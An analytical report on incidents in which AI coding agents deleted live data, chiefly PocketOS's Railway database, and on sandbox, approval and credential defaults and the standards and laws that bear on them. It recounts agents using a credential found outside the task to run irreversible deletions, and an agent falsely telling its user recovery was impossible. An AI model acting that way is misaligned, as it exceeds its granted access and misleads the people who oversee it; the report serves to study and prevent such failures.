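PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its founder Jer Crane was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, ended with the loss of the live database:

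1. The agent found that a credential in the staging environment didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with that token. Railway carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation.
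5. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared along with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

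Crane runs a software company and had written safety rules for the project, so this was not a beginner's set-up. It is unknown whether anyone saw the command before it ran, because he does not mention Cursor's approval mode. Another user had complained on Cursor's forum, in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, that the command allowlist did not stop other commands from running in the workspace. A user could easily have expected Cursor to ask for approval more often than it did.

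Railway's account differs from Crane's. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but an older API route did not. He adds that the backups only looked unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. This is consistent with the later recovery, although the business could not see any recent backup for three days.

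They also disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token has full control. Abdelwahab answers that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Most of the narrower types he lists limit where a token works rather than what it can do there, so Crane's complaint that a token for domain names could delete a disk is still partly valid.

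Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well, and delays the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how users choose a token's scope.

### Later reports in 2026

More losses have made the news since April, but most of the reports each rely on a single user's account. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that in July Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In August, the same model mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

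A developer wrote on Reddit in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes a folder containing such a link may follow it and delete the original files too. Claude Code had been starting in auto mode by default since August, but we don't know which mode the developer used, so the incident isn't evidence for or against that change.

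The largest loss may have been the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. In October, an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted it, and the backup system failed. The raw footage survived. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the story to sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor". Nothing published shows that this was a coding agent, so the incident is weak evidence about the defaults compared here.

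Non-programmers also continue to lose files. In November, a law professor asked Claude to renumber pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Restricting an agent to the folder it was asked to work on gives little protection if the notes are in that folder.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

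In the Replit, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and PocketOS cases, the agent wrote an apology that the press quoted widely. Crane calls his agent's text a written confession and relies on it for part of his account, so Futurism does not consider the account fully reliable.

A language model produces an apology the same way it produces any other answer. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* explains that these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that agents may try to please the user. If an upset user asks why the agent broke the rules, the agent is likely to admit to breaking them, regardless of what actually led to the command.

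In the PocketOS text, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's history, as evidence that it had broken its instructions. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it. The agent's other claims, such as having assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, may be true, but nobody has confirmed them.

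Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, so users should check the product's own recovery tools before they accept an agent's claim that data can't be recovered.

Other evidence is firmer. Crane and Railway both published the deletion request, and Railway confirmed the token's scope. Anyone with a Windows computer can test how `move` handles a missing folder. The Antigravity case is less certain than it looks, because press reports took the destructive command from the agent's review of its logs.

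### Controls that could have stopped each loss

The table shows how five controls apply to the five main cases. The last column shows whether backups could have limited the harm, because they do not stop a deletion.

| Case | File limits | Network limits | Approval | Separate credentials | Protected backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Only if the new folder was outside the workspace | No | Unlikely: the command matched the request | No | Yes |
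| Replit, July 2025 | No | Only by cutting off the live database | Probably: Lemkin had forbidden changes | Yes | Yes: a rollback recovered the data |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Yes, for everything outside the workspace | No | Possibly: the prompt would have shown `d:\` | No | Yes |
| Kiro, December 2025 | No | No: the work needed the connection | Probably, from a second engineer | Yes, with narrower rights | Little: the harm was the interruption |
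| PocketOS, April 2026 | Only by blocking the file with the token | Only if Railway's address was blocked | Possibly: the prompt would have shown `volumeDelete` | Yes | Yes, if PocketOS could have restored them at once |

Separate credentials would have prevented all three losses on live systems. For PocketOS, that would have meant a token that worked only in staging, with no production token on the machine. Separate credentials would not have helped Gupta or the photographer, who needed limits on the agent's file access or a backup on another disk.

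The approval column is the least certain because it depends on who reads the prompt. Lemkin would probably have refused a clear request to delete his database. The photographer would have had to notice that a path was too short. Some players of Wauters's browser game missed that kind of danger even while looking for threats.

### How far a local sandbox would have helped

A sandbox on the user's computer would have prevented most of the Antigravity loss. If the operating system lets commands write only to the workspace, `rmdir /s /q d:\` cannot delete the rest of the drive, whatever approval mode the user has chosen. The command might still have deleted the app itself if its folder was on that drive.

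A local sandbox would have made almost no difference in the Replit and Kiro cases. Replit's agent worked on Replit's machines, so Lemkin's own computer was never in danger. Kiro's operator had rights over a cloud service, and the task was to change that service.

The PocketOS incident is the hardest test of these defaults, because the agent sent its command from a user's computer to a live service. Under the defaults of late 2026, the same request to Railway would fail in Codex unless the user approved running it outside the sandbox. Cursor's sandbox would allow it only if Railway's address was on the allowlist. Claude Code would not sandbox the command by default, but its automated reviewer might block either the search for a token or the deletion.

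Each default would therefore have given PocketOS another chance to avoid the loss. However, a company that hosts its software with Railway has good reason to let its agent contact Railway, for example to check whether a new version is running. Once the user adds Railway's address to the allowlist, the sandbox permits the deletion too. The token is valid, so checking it would not reveal that the request is unwanted.

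A more detailed network rule would not easily solve this. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which harmless queries and destructive commands usually go to the same web address and differ in the text of the request. A filter that allowed only the HTTP methods normally used for reading would have stopped this deletion, but also blocked ordinary queries sent the same way.

The sandboxes also would not have kept the token from the agent, because all three products let agents read most of the disk by default. Blocking reads outside the project would have protected the token only if it was stored outside the project. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, concludes from Crane's post that the token was in the company's code.

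Railway recommends that agents use its MCP server instead of a token stored on disk. The user logs in through a browser, receives short-lived access and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The agent can then use only a fixed set of tools. This setup would have removed the step in which the agent found a powerful token by searching through files. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

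### Who is responsible

The argument for holding users responsible is that someone had to give the agent its access. PocketOS kept a token with full control on a machine where an agent was working, and the photographer used a mode that skips every approval prompt. Amazon makes this argument about its own engineers, saying that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Users are also the only ones who know which of their data are irreplaceable and can decide to keep a copy elsewhere.

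Amazon's argument is right about access but incomplete. Broad permissions cause damage only when somebody uses them badly, and an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete a working environment. Amazon was also in the unusual position of having made the agent, run the service and employed the user, and blaming the user's settings protected the reputation of a product it sells.

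Crane partly blames Cursor. He had paid for the most capable model, written explicit rules and relied on the guardrails against destructive commands that Cursor promised in its documentation. His best argument is that a model may not follow its instructions, so a company shouldn't present them as protection. The agent also looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and it is hard to blame Railway for that.

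Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had publicly responded when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. In Cursor's defence, it can't know what every token on a customer's disk controls, or which calls to an outside company are irreversible. Cursor has since described its automated reviewer as a convenience rather than a security boundary. That is more honest than promising guardrails, but it doesn't help users who can't judge commands themselves.

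Railway argues that it received a valid request and did what its API had always done. Companies' automated scripts depend on that behaviour, and Railway could not tell that an agent had sent the command. Crane replies that a single request should never be able to destroy a production database. He wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

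Railway chose instead to delay deletions by 48 hours. The delay protects users who would have approved a deletion by mistake, and it doesn't interrupt automated scripts, but someone has to notice the loss within that time. PocketOS noticed within minutes, though the owner of a small app with few visitors might take longer.

Railway could prevent a permanent loss with the least effort of the companies involved in the PocketOS case. One change to its API protected every customer, whichever agent they used and whether or not they knew about token scopes. That doesn't excuse the agent's conduct or PocketOS's storage of the token, but changing the API is a better first remedy than expecting every user to find and restrict every credential.

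Responsibility is less open to dispute in Lemkin's case because Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, with no separate infrastructure company involved. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes. Masad did not blame him for trusting that instruction, and Replit changed the default so that customers would not have to rely on such instructions.

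## Standards, laws and shared components

Replit and Railway made their defaults safer only after customers had lost data. An established norm of safe defaults would give vendors reason to act before a loss. The table applies four tests for such a norm to each control, as of early December 2026: whether most products have the setting on, whether changes to it go in one direction, whether an official text or published standard recommends it, and whether an authority can enforce it.

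| Control | On in most products? | Changes in one direction? | Recommended in writing? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File limits | In two of the four main local agents, for writing only | Mostly towards tighter limits | Yes, as isolation in general | Perhaps, under EU law from December 2027 |
| Network limits | In the same two, and in three of five cloud agents | No clear direction | Yes, as an allowlist "where possible" | Perhaps, for installed software |
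| Approval by a person | In one of three local agents | Away from people | Yes, for high-impact actions | Doubtful |
| Separate production database | In Replit but not in Lovable | In opposite directions | Only by implication | Probably not, for hosted builders |

No control passes all four tests. File limits come closest because vendors tightened them repeatedly in 2026. GitHub gave Copilot a sandbox. Cursor made a sandboxed mode its recommended default and later added an option to limit file reads. Claude Code is the main exception. In October 2025, Anthropic presented sandboxing as a safer alternative to asking permission for each action. But in August 2026, it replaced those permission requests as the default with an automated reviewer and left the sandbox off.

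Approval has changed just as consistently, but against the advice of security agencies, which want a person to approve risky actions. Claude Code and Cursor now send most approval decisions to a second model.

### Advice from security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). Its "Secure by default" section recommends "fail-safe by default" configurations, in which an agent that meets an uncertain situation stops and refers the matter to a person.

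This wording covers what happens after a failure, not whether a sandbox is on. If the sandbox cannot start, Cursor asks the user before running commands, which fits the advice, while Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs them without the sandbox.

The agencies recommend isolating agents to limit the damage from a failure and giving them only the access a task requires. They also recommend that a person approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means outgoing connections, and of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, only Codex sends requests for these to the user for approval by default.

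The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run, much like an automated reviewer. They list this as one of several layers, so it does not replace human approval. Their advice on approval is reasonable for rare decisions such as deleting a database, but harder to defend for every outgoing connection, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

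The guidance is written for government, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, not for individuals such as a freelancer who installs Claude Code. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The UK agency's summary, which New Business reprinted, reduces the advice on defaults to "Use secure defaults", explained as "safe configurations, secure protocols and appropriate validation". A vendor could claim to meet that whether its sandbox is on or off by default. The summary also refers readers to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI systems in general.

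*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a later document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, is more specific about networks. It includes the recommendation "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible." "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

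NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will find and exploit misconfigurations. That favours limits enforced by the operating system over written instructions. But the advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It does not specify which defaults vendors should give their customers.

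### Voluntary standards from NIST and OWASP

NIST writes standards but does not regulate companies. In February 2026 it started an initiative on AI agents (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

NIST's planned control overlays are the most likely source of a detailed baseline. An overlay selects measures from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, the only draft on the page was an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, so vendors of coding agents had no NIST overlay to follow.

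On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report that defines terms for attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The public can comment until 18 December. NIST intends the report to inform later standards, but vendors and testers can already use its terms to describe attacks consistently.

OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, published a list of ten risks for AI agents on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents it as a benchmark for the field. The list's principle of "least agency" concerns how freely an agent may act, as well as what it can reach. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the principle as "only granting agents the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks".

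Auth0, which sells login software, goes further, saying that an agent should earn autonomy and that it is "not a default setting". On that reading, Claude Code should not start in auto mode. But the wording is Auth0's own, and under TechRepublic's summary Anthropic could argue that long programming tasks require this much autonomy. OWASP cannot make a vendor comply with either version.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

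The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) is the only binding law among these texts, and it covers hardware and software sold in the EU market. Annex I requires products to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Annex I also requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces (the points where an attacker could get in) and to reduce the impact of incidents.

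The Act takes effect in stages:

- 10 December 2024: It entered into force.
- 11 June 2026: The rules on the bodies that assess products began to apply.
- 11 September 2026: Manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The EU's reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.
- 11 December 2027: The remaining requirements will apply, including the one on secure defaults.

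For another year, the Act will require vendors to report some security failures but not to ship a secure configuration. A sandbox that is off by design would be difficult to report as a vulnerability, even if users lose data as a result.

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to a coding agent depends on where the software runs. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the Act, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software only if users receive it in a form they can run on their own systems, for example by downloading or installing it. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside the Act. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, quotes guidance that the Act can cover standalone software such as apps.

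The desktop and command-line versions of Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor therefore appear to be in scope when their vendors supply them in the EU. Cloud agents and app builders used in a browser probably are not. That would exclude Replit and Lovable, many of whose customers cannot judge whether a command is safe.

The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product includes its "remote data processing solutions", so the Act may cover servers that an installed agent depends on, perhaps including those that run an automated reviewer. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the Commission's guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

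Products already on the market in December 2027 have to meet the requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Coding agents change constantly, so vendors and authorities will have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications. A change to the starting mode might count, because it can affect the user's risk more than a new feature does.

National authorities enforce the Act, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They will have to interpret "secure by default", because Annex I does not mention sandboxes or approval prompts. Annex I also ties the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so the manufacturer makes the first judgement about what is secure.

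Anthropic could argue that auto mode is a secure default because it blocks most dangerous commands, whereas a sandbox breaks tools such as Docker. An authority could answer that Codex and Cursor sandbox by default and remain usable, and that Anthropic already has a sandbox it could turn on by default. The authority's argument becomes stronger as more products sandbox by default, so common practice could affect how authorities interpret the law.

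### Two shared components

Vendors can reuse an existing sandbox instead of writing their own. Anthropic published the runtime behind Claude Code's sandbox as open source in October 2025 and urged other AI companies to consider adopting it. The runtime can restrict any process, including another company's agent or an MCP server, to the folders and hosts a developer specifies. Developers can also supply their own proxy with stricter rules on outgoing traffic.

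Microsoft's component, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), is open source. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of MXC on 2 June. Cornelißen reports that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October, the same day as Copilot's sandbox, which builds on it.

MXC is a layer above the operating system's own sandboxing tools. According to the blogger dsebastien, an app passes MXC a policy, a container type and the command to run, and MXC translates the policy for bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS or ProcessContainer on Windows. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes one policy model for isolation methods ranging from single processes and login sessions to small virtual machines, which Microsoft still plans to add.

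Both components standardise how a product enforces a limit, but not what the limit is or whether it is on. According to Microsoft, each developer chooses the limits for an app or agent, and Windows then applies them.

Suppose two products adopt MXC, and a user of each installs the charting package with the hostile script. One product's policy hides `~/.aws/credentials` and blocks unknown hosts, so the theft fails. The other's policy allows reading the whole disk and contacting any address, so the script steals the key even though MXC works correctly. A product that includes MXC but leaves it off gives no protection either.

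Products that use shared sandbox components can still leave the sandbox off by default. Claude Code uses Anthropic's runtime and Copilot uses MXC, but they are the only two of the four main local agents that start with the sandbox off. Enforcement can also differ under a common policy. For example, Copilot's network limit is weaker on Windows.

A shared component still has advantages. A repair can reach every product that uses it, and a small developer gets a sandbox without hiring specialists in three operating systems. But one flaw could also expose all of those products. If vendors published their policies in a common format, outsiders could compare defaults instead of piecing them together from documentation.

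### The case for a required baseline

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that respondents most often recommended combining minimal access, isolation and runtime controls. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer outside the model to be deterministic, so that it always gives the same answer in the same situation. A sandbox meets this description, but an automated reviewer does not because it is itself a model.

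Two respondents cited attacks that got past model-based defences more than 90% of the time. The attackers had adapted to the defences, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude Code's or Cursor's reviewer fails. Some respondents sell the security products they recommend, so their agreement matters less than their reasoning that an attacker who can persuade one model may be able to persuade another.

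A better argument for requiring sandboxes is that users are unlikely to ask for them. In Prasakis's survey, most people who had never used a sandbox had never considered using one, so vendors have little commercial reason to turn sandboxing on. Beginners are even less able to ask for it.

A short baseline could require that, by default, an agent's commands write only inside the workspace, cannot read the usual credential folders and contact only listed hosts. If the sandbox failed to start, the product would stop and ask the user. An app builder would keep the agent from changing the live database until the user published. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor would have to change, because each lets commands read credential files by default.

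The baseline might not need a new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, governments may require it in contracts, and insurers may make it a condition of coverage. An agent vendor that wanted federal customers would then have to comply, even though NIST cannot fine it. This is a prediction, and there is not yet an overlay for agents that courts or insurers could use.

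### The case against one

Coding agents change faster than rules do, so a requirement that named particular settings could be obsolete before it took effect. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic changed the starting mode of Claude Code several times for different groups of users. Cursor changed its recommended default in May, and most individual users can no longer use Gemini CLI.

Regulation could also preserve a weak control. A regulator writing rules in 2025 might well have required a person to approve each shell command, since that was Claude Code's default and seemed cautious. Vendors would then have had to keep those prompts, even after Anthropic's experiment showed that they stopped few dangerous commands.

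This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a mechanism but weaker against rules that prescribe a result, such as "An installation script cannot send a stored key to an unlisted host." That rule would apply equally to a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine, and testers could recheck it after every release.

Users' needs also differ. A developer who runs Codex in a disposable container may gain nothing from a second sandbox, which might not start there. The Cyber Resilience Act partly accommodates such cases through its exception for tailor-made products. A rule can also require sandboxing by default and still let users turn it off, which accommodates experts without leaving beginners unprotected.

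Strict limits also reduce how much work agents finish. In *The Hardened Agent Playbook*, Vaughan (2026) argues that benchmarks run with full permissions overstate what agents achieve in a company's own systems. Vaughan cites *Permission Denied*, a study that based its restrictions on NIST's controls. The average loss in finished work was modest, but the worst-affected model lost enough that its users would notice.

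The most serious objection to strict defaults is that they may lead people to use bypass mode. In June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started in that mode. A user who bypasses all restrictions to avoid one obstacle has less protection than under a looser default.

However, that figure reflects frequent prompts, and a sandbox that rarely interrupts work may frustrate users far less. OpenAI could test the objection much more directly by checking its logs for how many Codex users turn off the sandbox.

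The design of exceptions also matters, because users have less reason to remove all network limits if they can allow one more website just as easily. In Codex, removing all limits is easier, and a baseline that covered only the default setting would not address this.

Small developers may also find a baseline expensive. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that only ACT, a trade group for app developers, raised this concern directly in its comments to NIST. They see little sign that one company could dictate the standard, because the respondents work in many parts of the industry. But they warn that whichever design NIST chooses could give its maker a lasting advantage. Cognition, for example, recommends virtual machines over containers, and a rule requiring virtual machines would burden vendors that rely on lighter sandboxes. Free components reduce the cost of building a sandbox, but not the cost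 of testing it and responding to users when it blocks their work.

### Comparable disclosure of defaults

Requiring vendors to disclose their defaults would be a smaller step. Each vendor would publish the same dated table for every version, with entries for:

- the folders that commands can read and change
- the network addresses they can contact
- who approves an action
- which parts of the agent run outside the sandbox
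- what happens when the sandbox cannot start
- whether the agent can change live data

Frequent releases are less of a problem for disclosure, because a changed default needs only a new entry in the table. The table would also have exposed the discrepancy between Cursor's changelog and its security page about whether commands need approval. Vendors that use a common policy format could generate some entries automatically, which would reduce mistakes.

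The Cyber Resilience Act will require part of this information from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to tell users how to use the product securely and which foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, may create significant security risks. But Annex II sets no common table for defaults, so disclosures from two compliant vendors could still be hard to compare.

Disclosure would mainly help company security teams, researchers and reviewers. The hairdresser with a booking app is unlikely to read a table of file permissions, and would benefit only if an employer or product reviewer used the table to recommend a safer choice, or if public comparison led the vendor to change the default.
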